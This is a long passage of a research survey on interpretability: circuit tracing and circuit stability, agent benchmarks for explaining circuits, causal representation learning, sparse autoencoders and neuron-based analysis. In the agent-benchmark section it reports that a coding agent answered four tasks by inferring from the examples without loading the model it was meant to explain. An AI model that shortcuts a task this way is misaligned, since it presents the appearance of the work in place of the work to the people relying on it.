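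Nobody can interpret the error nodes, and because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information moved between words but not why. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the cases they published are successes, and that even these show only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Outside researchers can now try the method on open models with the software in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

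### Do the same circuits come back?

A circuit is weak evidence about a mechanism if a slightly different experiment would have produced another circuit. Méloux and colleagues tested whether this happens in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, using three standard language tasks. They first computed exact patching effects in GPT-2 for each input separately, and found that an edge's effect typically varied across inputs by about half its average size. With attribution patching, the variation was often larger than the average.

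They then drew 100 random resamples of each dataset and used each resample to search for a circuit. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of edges the circuits shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them, so 1 means identical and 0 means no overlap. The average score was 0.56 across resamples, 0.79 across newly generated datasets and 0.80 across paraphrased prompts.

The search settings also affected the resulting circuit. In one Llama model, two combinations of settings gave different circuits for picking a later year than the one in the prompt. One circuit had 10 edges and the other had 28, and they shared only three (an overlap of 0.086). Yet both disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs. On the other two tasks, this model's circuits disagreed with the full model on roughly 70–80% of inputs, so some of the instability comes from comparing circuits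 that matched the model poorly.

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report overlap across at least 100 resamples, justify their settings, and vary the intervention. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is at least 0.8.

Makou and colleagues asked whether different circuits compute different things. They used a task in which the model copies from a repeated sequence, so that after "A B C D … A B C" it should output D. They filled the sequences with tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed control condition. They ran three ACDC searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

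In the largest model, adding the edges that appeared in only one condition to the edges common to all five raised accuracy almost as much on other bands (73 percentage points) as on the band they came from (76 points). The overlap between circuits had suggested specialisation, because in every model two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands, but the largest model's averages were only 0.385 and 0.366. In all but the smallest model, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

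A method that misses real differences would give the same result, so the team also trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised table, depending on the first token. Separate tests confirmed that the two rules used different components in six of these models. In all six, the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, so the method can detect specialisation.

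In the largest model, circuits from the rarer bands reached 92% accuracy on common tokens, but circuits from the common bands reached only 72% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the larger size of the rare-token circuits. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, it reversed in four of the five models, which supports their view that it is not a general effect of token frequency.

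They advise repeating each search, keeping the edges that most searches select, and testing every circuit on every condition. They also warn against a common shortcut that keeps all the outgoing edges of any component with at least one selected edge. The shortcut raised the apparent accuracy of one set of edges by as much as 85 percentage points. The study did not examine whether circuits differ between token positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) say in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that existing methods ignore such differences.

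Attribution graphs made of sparse features can also mispredict the effect of an intervention. Many sparse autoencoders score every feature, keep a fixed number with the highest scores, and set the rest to zero. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) shows that tiny changes near this cutoff can have large effects. Suppose an autoencoder keeps two features, and the top three scores are 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. If an intervention lowers the second score to 2.8, that feature's value falls from 3.0 to 0, while the third feature's value rises from 0 to 2.9. A standard attribution graph keeps the original selection fixed, so it predicts only a change of −0.2 in the second feature.

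Li tested five public pairs of autoencoders of this kind, each pair covering two neighbouring layers of a small Pythia model. Removing one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74–89% of cases. Li's alternative, the margin graph, predicts the new scores and then selects the top features again. On the main pair, this cut the median error in predicted feature values from 0.739 to 0.121, where predicting no change gives an error of 1.

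The cutoff also affects comparisons between autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point. Li translated one autoencoder's graph into another's features and recovered 85% of the graph with all the features, but only 47% with just the active ones. Most of what was lost came from features just below the cutoff.

Better predictions of features did not improve predictions of behaviour. On subject–verb agreement, the margin graph's average error in predicting the change in the model's output was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. Li therefore recommends selecting again only to learn which features an intervention turns on or off. To get only the new feature values, Li advises running the model again, which was faster for the numbers of interventions timed.

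The problem depends heavily on how an autoencoder selects features. The standard graph's error was only 0.075 in an autoencoder that keeps every feature with a positive score. In Anthropic's transcoder, a feature instead jumps from zero once it passes its own threshold, so these figures do not measure how much the problem affects its graphs.

### How far AI agents can do the work

Software can now find circuits with little human help, but explaining them still takes a lot of expert time. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), Khan, Kohli and colleagues built a benchmark from 84 small transformers with 163 labelled components. Each transformer follows a known program, such as computing what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", so the correct explanation is known.

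Khan and colleagues' agent, HyVE, receives the circuit and some example inputs and outputs. For each component, it records observations, proposes a role and writes code to test the proposal by intervention. If the test fails, it tries again, up to three times. Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models. They also gave three of those models a harder circuit, which has ten components and adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary trained model.

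| Model running the agent | Component's type correct | Overall task correct | Code ran without error | Llama components fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 62% | Not tested |

The scores for component type are less impressive than they look because there are only five types, and always choosing the most common one would be right 44% of the time. The agents' written descriptions of each component scored at most 0.59 out of 1. Gemini did poorly on Llama mostly because it treated activity that merely accompanied the answer as a cause of it.

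The three stronger models usually proposed roles that fitted their observations, and most failures came later, during testing. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but nearly half of its attempts to run code failed. Claude's code usually worked, but its experiments were often incomplete. Newer models may have fewer of these problems.

Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It identified the overall task as often as HyVE did, about 77% of the time. But it ran a causal intervention in only 15 of the 31, and in four it inferred the answer from the examples without loading the model it was supposed to explain. The researchers recommend using such agents as assistants and accepting an explanation only after it passes a causal test.

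## Do learned representations capture the causal structure of the data?

Learned representations can capture the causal structure of the data, but researchers have shown this mainly for small systems, under assumptions that ordinary text does not meet. Causal representation learning studies the world that produced the data, whereas circuits and causal abstractions describe how a network computes.

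### Why observations alone are not enough

In causal representation learning, hidden causes c produce observations x, such as images, through an unknown function g:

x = g(c)

The learner sees only x and has to recover both c and the causal links among its parts.

Photos of two balls on a rail can fit two different causal graphs. The first ball stops at a random position c₁. The second rolls towards it and stops a random distance d further along, so c₂ = c₁ + d and the causal graph has an arrow from c₁ to c₂. But a learner could instead describe every photo by the first ball's position c₁ and the gap d. These are independent, so this graph has no arrow. If g(c₁, c₂) generates the photos from the two positions, then h(c₁, d) = g(c₁, c₁ + d) generates exactly the same photos from the first position and the gap, so no number of photos can show which graph is right.

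*Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2026) gives a general argument that hidden causes are not identifiable from the data alone. A matching change to g can cancel any one-to-one change to the hidden variables, leaving the data the same. Identifying the causes therefore requires further evidence or assumptions that determine them except for harmless changes such as renaming or rescaling. This standard also matters for causal claims about networks themselves.

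### What extra evidence adds

Suppose someone places the second ball at random, without looking at the first. Its position no longer depends on c₁, as an intervention on c₂ should ensure, but the gap now does. If each intervention is known to set one variable independently of the others, a learner can therefore reject the description that uses the gap.

Different kinds of evidence give different guarantees. The table draws on the review and results in *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2026).

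| Evidence | Condition on g | What the learner can recover |
|---|---|---|
| For each variable, one intervention that cuts it off from its causes | Linear | The graph, and each variable up to order and scale |
| For each variable, one intervention that only changes how it responds to its causes | Linear | Which variables are upstream of which, and each variable mixed with those upstream of it |
| For each variable, two different interventions that cut it off from its causes, plus data without interventions | Can be nonlinear | The graph and the variables |
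| At least as many environments as hidden variables | Linear, with linear causal links and non-Gaussian noise | The graph, and each variable possibly mixed with some of its direct causes |

Environments are datasets that share the same causal graph but differ in the strengths of the links or in the noise, such as records from different hospitals. If the rail's slope changed how strongly the first ball's position affected the second's, data from several slopes would reveal the arrow from the first position to the second. The data still would not show whether the second variable was the second ball's position or the gap between the balls.

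Sparsity would help a learner choose between the two descriptions. The pixels that show the second ball depend only on c₂ in the first description, but on both c₁ and d in the second, so a learner that assumes few dependencies will choose positions. Time order helps with the direction of arrows between time steps, which must all point forwards because an effect cannot precede its cause.

Environments can also help a learner choose between assumptions about causal structure. In medical data, a disease may cause one measurement and share a hidden cause with another, and each structure implies that a different relationship stays constant across hospitals. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) compares three such structures. Its method favours the structure whose constant relationship a representation can satisfy while keeping the information needed for prediction.

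### Hidden causes that are on or off

Zhang and colleagues show that passive data from a single environment can be enough if the hidden causes are discrete. In the simplest version each cause is on or off, such as whether a student has mastered a skill, and each observed variable depends on only some of the causes. The main conditions are:

- Every combination of hidden values is possible, and no independence arises from causal effects that happen to cancel out.
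- Each cause affects at least three observed variables, and no cause's set of affected variables contains another's.
- An observed variable's expected response is higher when all its causes are on than when any of them is off.

Two hidden causes, each either on or off, have four possible joint states, and there are 24 ways to relabel these states. The conditions on which cause affects what rule out all but eight. Those eight come from swapping the two causes' names and from reversing "on" and "off" for either or both. The last condition rules out the reversals, leaving two relabellings that differ only in which cause comes first.

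The guarantee holds for all but a negligible set of parameter values. It ensures that the data identify the hidden causes up to their names, but they may not determine the direction of every causal arrow, as is usual with data collected without interventions.

The method first estimates the joint distribution of the hidden causes and how those causes affect the observations. It then draws samples of the causes from the estimated distribution and runs a standard causal discovery algorithm on them. In simulations with five hidden causes and 10,000 samples, it made no errors (missing, extra or reversed arrows) in 100 runs for each of three graphs, while an earlier method averaged about 22. The largest simulation had 13 hidden causes and 39 observed variables. With 7,000 samples and a true graph of 81 arrows, the method averaged about one error on continuous data but 14 on yes-or-no data.

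Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on 10,000 computer-generated images of a seesaw. Two balls on one side make a ball on the other side more likely to rise, which can reveal a fourth ball behind it. The researchers reduced each image to 256 black or white cells and specified four hidden causes. The method then recovered the graph exactly. This goes slightly beyond the theory, because the fourth ball is never visible when the seesaw is down, so some combinations of hidden values are impossible.

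Their third test used the time that 620 American students spent on 29 mathematics questions. The resulting graph of seven skills looked sensible, with "knowing", "applying" and "reasoning" in a chain. But nobody knows the true graph, and the designers of the mathematics questions had already specified which skills each one required.

### Learning from pixels by intervention

An agent that can act on its surroundings can also use the effects of its actions as evidence. *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated scenes in which an agent sets one object's state and observes what happens to the others. The agent is told what the variables are and trains on images labelled with their values, so only the graph and the mechanisms are unknown. The method also assumes that the graph has no loops, that no hidden factor affects two variables, and that each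 intervention changes only its target's mechanism.

The agent first learns to read the variables from images and corrects its readings using interventions with known values. Independence tests then suggest which variables are linked. To find the direction of a link, the agent sets each of the two variables in turn and checks whether the other changes.

In a controlled domino experiment, adding either 1,800 or 3,600 records from interventions recovered the true causal graph. Adding the same number of passive observations instead left the direction of six links undetermined. Choosing intervention targets strategically did not reduce the number of records needed, compared with intervening on each variable in turn.

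Across the full set of eight scenes, the system made no errors in two, one with physically simulated dominoes and one where a robot picks up and places objects. It made between four and nine errors in each of the others. One of those, a balance, has only five variables and therefore ten possible links, and the system got six of them wrong. It still made fewer errors than two earlier systems in six of the eight scenes.

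Reading the variables more accurately did not guarantee better predictions. When Ding and colleagues retrained the part that reads the variables along with the part that draws images, the average reading error was 12% lower than with their own correction method, but the error in predicting an intervention's effects on other variables was twice as high. For interventions larger than those in training, it was three times as high. The retraining changed several things at once, so the comparison does not show which change was responsible.

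### The distance to a frontier model

These methods work with a handful of known or countable variables, but a frontier language model deals with an enormous number of concepts that nobody has listed. Zhang and colleagues' method assigns a probability to every combination of hidden values, which means 8,192 probabilities for 13 on-or-off causes and more than a billion for 30. Chen and colleagues' guarantee needs at least one environment per hidden variable, so a thousand concepts would require at least a thousand sufficiently different collections of text. Also, nobody can rerun the events behind the training text with one cause changed.

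Chen and colleagues applied their method to language models as a proof of concept. They used GPT-4 and DeepSeek to write news stories, fairy tales and plain texts, and treated these three types of text as three environments. They took the final hidden states of six older or smaller models as they processed the stories, and looked for three variables: a story's background, its condition and its ending. Based on common sense, they expected the background to affect the other two and the condition to affect the ending. Across the six models, the method found 15 of the 18 expected arrows, compared with eight for an earlier method. It found all three arrows in half of the models.

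This is only weak evidence that the models represent causal structure. The expected graph contains every arrow possible among three ordered variables, so the test cannot show whether the method would leave out an incorrect arrow.

### Reading a causal graph from attention

Some researchers argue that transformers learn causal structure as a by-product of prediction. An early version of this idea reads the graph from attention. In *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023) compare two equations:

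- In a linear causal model, X = (I − G)⁻¹ΛU. G holds the direct effects, U the independent noise and Λ the size of the noise.
- In an attention layer, Z = AV. A holds the attention weights, V the information each token offers and Z the output.

They treat the attention matrix A as the counterpart of (I − G)⁻¹Λ, which combines effects along all paths, so a high weight between two tokens may reflect an indirect link through a third. To find the direct links, they compute the correlations implied by AAᵀ in the last attention layer and pass them to a causal discovery algorithm, which returns a separate graph for each input.

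The argument assumes that a causal model generated each input sequence, and that the columns of V behave like independent noise. Rohekar and colleagues used the inferred graphs to find small sets of words that explained a model's classification of film reviews. For 60-token reviews, their sets averaged 3.5 tokens, compared with 6.4 and 13.1 for two methods based directly on attention. Shorter explanations are useful, but they don't show that the graphs are correct, and the researchers did not test the argument on sequences with a known causal graph.

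### Reading a causal graph from gradients

Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, use gradients instead, and they do test against known graphs. They train a transformer to predict the next values of several time series from their recent past, then measure how sensitive each prediction is to each past value. For a past value x and a target y, the quantity is

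H = E[(∂ log p(y | past) / ∂x)²]

They prove that x is a direct cause of y exactly when H is greater than zero, provided that four main conditions hold:

- No hidden factor creates a false link between y and past values that do not cause it.
- Causes take at least one time step to act.
- The model's input reaches far enough back to include every cause.
- No effects cancel out exactly.

If the noise is Gaussian with constant variance, H is proportional to the average squared gradient of the best prediction. For example, if Bₜ = 0.8Aₜ₋₁ + noise and Cₜ = 0.5Bₜ₋₁ + noise, then Aₜ₋₂ helps predict Cₜ, but only through Bₜ₋₁. Given Bₜ₋₁, the model's best prediction of Cₜ is 0.5Bₜ₋₁. The squared gradient is 0.25 for B and 0 for A, so only B counts as a direct cause of C.

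A trained network never gives exact zeros, so the method computes a related relevance score and keeps the three highest-scoring candidates for each variable. The table compares its results with those of standard algorithms on simulated data. The F1 score combines the share of reported arrows that are real with the share of real arrows that are reported, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | Linear, 10 variables | Linear, 100 variables | Nonlinear, 25 variables | Nonlinear, 100 variables |
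|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with gradients | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| VAR-LiNGAM (assumes linear effects) | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DYNOTEARS (fits a linear graph) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| PCMCI (independence tests) | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

The transformer only matches the best standard methods on linear data, but does much better on large nonlinear systems. Part of its lead over PCMCI comes from the cutoff, which keeps three candidate causes for each variable, the same as the average number in the simulator. PCMCI didn't use this number, and on linear data with 100 variables it found every real arrow but also about nine false ones for each real one. On some smaller nonlinear systems the two methods were close, and on one type PCMCI scored slightly higher, at 0.62 against the transformer's 0.58.

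Hidden causes are a more serious problem. On linear data, the transformer's score fell from 0.95 with no hidden causes to 0.86 with three and 0.60 with ten. Wang and colleagues suggest passing the transformer's graph to an algorithm designed to handle hidden causes, which improved the results.

The theorem applies to any model that predicts well enough, not only to transformers, despite the paper's title. A simple convolutional network did about as well as the transformer in many simulations, and a two-layer network did better than the transformer on real medical data. The transformers were tiny, with at most four layers. In the four-layer version, attention weights revealed little about the causal graph, which is evidence against using the 2023 approach on deep models. Chronos-2, a large pretrained forecasting model, forecast new linear data fairly well without further training, but the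 graphs extracted from it were poor.

The result does not easily extend to language models. In "The glass broke because Anna dropped it", the effect comes before the cause, so word order is not a reliable guide to causal order. The events described and the writer's intentions are also hidden causes of many words, which probably violates the first condition. Gradients would still show which words influenced the model's prediction, but not how the events in the text caused one another.

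### What an agent would gain

A good causal representation would let an agent predict the effects of its actions. A robot that has learned the domino scene could say that tipping the second domino will ring the bell, and that the bell would not have rung if the robot had left the domino alone. Both statements could be accurate, and the robot could check them by experiment.

Neither would explain why the robot tipped that domino. The robot might say "to ring the bell" when its controller tips whichever domino is nearest. To test this, an engineer could disconnect the bell and show the robot that the bell no longer rings. If the robot still tips the nearest domino, its knowledge of the bell was correct but did not determine its choice.

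## Can a network's causal variables be found without a prior hypothesis?

In small simulated systems, researchers can recover causal variables without a prior hypothesis. The most direct attempt on trained networks clearly recovered only one expected variable and did not test whether setting that variable changes the output.

The tests of causal abstraction described earlier require someone to propose a high-level model first. People can do this for two-digit addition because they know how to add, but not for a network that predicts how proteins fold, because nobody knows a procedure that the network might be following. The same problem arises in familiar tasks when the real cause is unexpected, like the customer's threat in the shop assistant example. An unsupervised method might find such a cause without anyone suspecting it first.

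### Factors between groups of neurons

In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) learn the high-level model from low-level measurements alone. They assume that neurons influence one another through a small number of hidden summaries, called factors. A group of neurons determines a factor's value, which then influences a group of later neurons.

Suppose there are six neurons and two factors:

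- Factor Z₁ reads neurons 1 and 2, and drives neurons 4 and 5.
- Factor Z₂ reads neurons 2 and 3, and drives neurons 5 and 6.

Leaving out the factors gives a graph of which neurons influence which. This graph can be written as a table in which 1 means that the neuron in the row influences the neuron in the column.

| | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Neuron 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
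| Neuron 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The low-rank assumption is that far fewer factors than neurons can produce the whole table. Here two factors are enough, because the row for neuron 2 is a combination of the other two rows.

Many sets of factors could produce the same table. For example, splitting one factor into two identical ones would have no observable effect. The anchor condition rules this out by requiring every factor to have at least one neuron that feeds no other factor and at least one neuron that no other factor drives. Neurons 1 and 4 are anchors for Z₁, and neurons 3 and 6 for Z₂.

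Nobody has to know the anchors in advance, because they can be identified from the table. The row for neuron 2 contains all of another row, so neuron 2 cannot be an anchor. The rows for neurons 1 and 3 contain no other row, so each shows exactly what a single factor drives. Comparing the columns in the same way shows what feeds each factor.

Saulus and colleagues prove four results:

1. If neurons do interact through such factors, the model over the factors alone is a causal abstraction of the neurons. Setting one neuron usually changes a factor's formula without fixing its value. If Z₁ = x₁ + x₂, for instance, setting x₁ to 5 gives Z₁ = 5 + x₂.
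2. Under the anchor condition, the graph among the neurons determines the factors' connections, except for the factors' names.
3. The values of a factor are fixed only up to a one-to-one recoding. If each factor is a linear function of its neurons, the only freedom left is to shift and rescale it.
4. If the learned functions have no abrupt jumps, a bound on the learned abstraction's error shrinks in proportion as the training objective improves.

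The second result assumes that the true graph among the neurons is known, but the method has to learn it from data. Learning the graph requires further assumptions that there are no unmeasured common causes, that no effects cancel out, and that each factor has at least two input neurons. The results also assume that the number of factors is known.

During training, the method keeps three probabilities for each neuron and factor: the probability that the neuron feeds the factor, that the factor drives the neuron, and that they have no link. At each step it samples a graph from these probabilities, computes the factors from their input neurons, and uses them to predict the neurons they drive. The objective favors predictions that make the recorded activations probable, and leaves out any neuron that the experimenter set by hand. The graph must have no loops, an anchor on each side of every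 factor, and few links. In a layered network, a factor's inputs must come from earlier layers than its outputs.

### Tests with known factors

Saulus and colleagues first tried the method on simulated systems with 16 to 128 variables and three to eight factors. They generated five random graphs for each setting and trained at least 60 models on each graph. They kept the model that best predicted held-out data while meeting the constraints, so they did not use the true factors to choose it.

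Across 13 settings, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones, where 1 is perfect. The correlations fell to 0.64 and 0.62 in two other settings, where neurons and factors depended on each other nonlinearly. In those two settings, the theory guarantees only a one-to-one recoding of the true factors, so a lower linear correlation is expected. A measure that allows nonlinear relationships gave 0.70 and 0.79.

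The researchers found that even a random mixture of the true factors scores well, which makes an average of 0.83 less impressive. In the six settings where they report this baseline, the mixtures scored 0.64 to 0.70 and the learned factors scored 0.73 to 0.93. In the weakest of the six, the method beat the mixture by only 0.05.

Interventions added little in these simulations. In one linear setting with 64 variables, training on passive data alone gave 0.83, compared with 0.81 for a mix of passive and interventional data.

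### Divisibility by 6

For a test on real networks, the researchers trained five small ones to decide whether a number below one million is divisible by 6. A person would check that the last digit is even and that the digits add up to a multiple of 3. Each network had three hidden layers of 32 neurons and was almost perfectly accurate.

The researchers recorded the activity of all 96 neurons on 200,000 numbers. They added 48,000 runs in which they set one neuron to a value from its usual range and recorded the effect on later neurons. They then used the method to look for three factors. The table shows how well the best-matching factor tracked each concept, averaged over the five networks. The second measure also detects curved relationships.

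| Concept | Linear correlation | Dependence of any shape |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Divisible by 6 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Sum of the digits | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Divisible by 5 (control) | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Divisible by 7 (control) | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Divisible by 11 (control) | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The method clearly found evenness but barely found divisibility by 3. It tracked the sum of the digits about as weakly as it tracked divisibility by 5, a property irrelevant to the task. The linear score for divisibility by 6 is not evidence of a second concept. Among whole numbers, being even and being divisible by 6 correlate at 0.45, so a factor that tracks only evenness, at 0.80, should correlate with divisibility by 6 at about 0.80 × 0.45 = 0.36.

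The paper's headline comparison is 0.72 for the expected concepts against 0.07 for the controls. The 0.72 figure comes from pairing factors with the concepts they fit best, which hides how uneven the results are. The plain average over the four expected concepts is 0.48.

Saulus and colleagues point out that a low score could mean that the method failed or that the network uses some shortcut that works only up to a million. Testing the method on networks that follow a known program, like the 84 small transformers in the circuit-explaining benchmark, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

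The theory also fits the network only loosely. Every neuron in a layer feeds every neuron in the next, so three factors with sparse links can only approximate the real computation. The researchers intervened on neurons to gather data, but they never set a factor to a new value to see whether the network's answer changed. They leave such steering experiments to future work.

### Sparse autoencoders as an alternative to neurons

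Any method of this kind must start from a list of low-level variables. Saulus and colleagues used single neurons, which many interpretability researchers had come to regard as the wrong units. Anthropic (2023) noted that many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated inputs, such as one in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a combination of neurons.

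Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo this mixing. An encoder turns an activation vector h into a long list of feature values c, most of them zero. A decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up one fixed direction per feature, each multiplied by its value:

ĥ = b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector and the d's are the feature directions. Training reduces the squared difference between ĥ and h while limiting how many features are active. Suppose b is zero and the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is then either 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third. Training favours the third direction alone because it describes the activation with one feature instead of two, but the network may not use that direction for anything.

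### Causal concept graphs

In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) learned directed graphs over sparse autoencoder features. They trained autoencoders with 256 features on layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model, using 300 questions from each of three reasoning benchmarks. For each benchmark, they took the 64 most frequently active features and fitted an equation that predicts each feature from a weighted sum of the others, with penalties for loops and for too many arrows. The graphs had 226 to 260 arrows.

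A test of one graph compared 20 features that have many outgoing arrows with 20 random ones. It set each feature to zero and measured the average change in the features it points to. The features with many outgoing arrows had 5.65 times the effect of the random ones. Features chosen by how much their activation varied had 3.38 times the effect, and those chosen by the size of their activation had 2.48 times.

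However, Meherab and colleagues calculated these changes inside the fitted equations and never altered an activation in GPT-2. The effect of removing a feature is its activation multiplied by the weight of its arrow. The score therefore shows that features with many arrows in the fitted graph have large effects there. Random features often have no outgoing arrows, so many of the ratios reach the researchers' cap of 10.

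A deeper problem is that all 64 features come from layer 12. GPT-2 computes a layer's activations from earlier layers, so one of these features can't cause another during the same run. The arrows may instead show which concepts tend to occur together in the questions, or which share an earlier cause.

Saulus and colleagues have somewhat stronger evidence, because their data include real interventions on neurons and their arrows follow the order of the layers. But neither team tested a discovered variable with an interchange intervention, which would set the variable inside a trained network and compare the output with the high-level model's prediction.

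### Are sparse features causally necessary?

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) intervened on individual features, each tied to a single token (a word or part of a word). They chose these features because removing one should make the model less likely to produce its token. They subtracted each feature's contribution from the residual stream and compared the change in the token's logit with the change from removing other features of similar strength. Removing the token's own feature lowered the logit significantly more in 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of one model with one type of autoencoder.

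Most of the effects were small. Features for ordinary nouns made up about half of the sample, and removing one lowered the token's logit by 0.06 on average. The average was 0.52 for number features. Removing a feature from an early layer mostly disrupted the layers after it, while removing one from a late layer changed the output directly.

A feature's causal role also depended on which autoencoder produced it. After a feature was removed, the token's rank in a prediction read from the same layer stayed within twice its original value for 96–98% of features from LlamaScope autoencoders, compared with 62–71% for GemmaScope autoencoders on two Gemma 2 models. The two collections cover different language models, which could explain the gap. Another comparison avoided this problem by using two types of autoencoder on the same Gemma models and matching features for the same token. One type's features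 had clearly larger effects on later layers. Cho and colleagues advise researchers to repeat their causal tests whenever they switch autoencoders.

A feature's label is a poor guide to what the feature causes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of informal early results, describes two features that both respond to the word "green" and promote green-related words. Asked for the colour of grass, the model answered "Green". Suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second did not change it. The second feature feeds later features for numerical colour codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green and suppressed this feature, the model gave the code for blue.

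The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to work out which of three to five similar features would change an answer. They scored its rankings from 0 (the right feature always first) to 1, with 0.5 expected by chance. Given only the texts that most activate each feature, Claude scored 0.457. When it also saw the words each feature promotes and the later features each one feeds into, its score improved to 0.355, which is still far from reliable.

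### The case for neurons

In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. A neuron in a transformer's MLP adds one fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. Switching the neuron off therefore intervenes on the network itself, which avoids reconstruction error and doesn't require choosing an autoencoder.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., January 2026) showed that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with autoencoder features. On a subject–verb agreement task, a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's behaviour.

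Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, attributes much of the early evidence for superposition to flawed network designs and weak tools. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce some of that evidence. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job, and another 7% or so had two related jobs.

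The essay attributes many odd-looking neurons to gradual growth. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This is plausible, but it makes the 90% figure hard to test, because a lenient enough judge can find a relation between almost any two things a neuron detects. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on what counts as one thing and on how much weak activations count, and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

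A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), offers firmer evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its many small MLPs, called experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote descriptions of neurons, which another model used to simulate the neurons' activity. Replacing the real activity with the simulated activity undid 73% of the reversible damage caused by switching the neurons off. This test is more informative than checking whether a description sounds plausible, because the description has to be good enough to replace the neuron. However, it covers only strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons do have unrelated roles.

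Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, look at what a neuron contributes as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributes "John" for seemingly unrelated inputs: text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off and moving their outputs to other layers.

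In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do, but are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Readable neurons would be better inputs for causal discovery, but a neuron that contributes "John" is not a variable for who wrote the Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. A method would therefore still have to work out which neurons act together, as Saulus and colleagues' factors are meant to do.

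Sparse features also need grouping, because an autoencoder can split one concept across several of them. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) study representations that store each concept in a block of coordinates. Two trained models may divide the same block differently, so setting one coordinate can mean different things in each. They prove that setting the whole block keeps its meaning, as long as the correspondence between blocks and concepts is updated to match. They illustrate this only in a small synthetic experiment.

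### The distance to frontier models

The number of neurons a model needs on each token grows with the size of the model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, which has 27 billion parameters, while the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

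By these figures, the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, roughly 14,000 times as many as the divisibility networks. Resetting each neuron on 500 inputs, as Saulus and colleagues did, would take about 665 million runs instead of 48,000. The number of factors would also be unknown, and probably far greater than three. Access to frontier models is a further problem, and testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the Goodfire results apply to models with unpublished designs.

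Anthropic's interpretability team can study such models directly but has moved away from trying to decompose them completely. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of particular unwanted behaviours.

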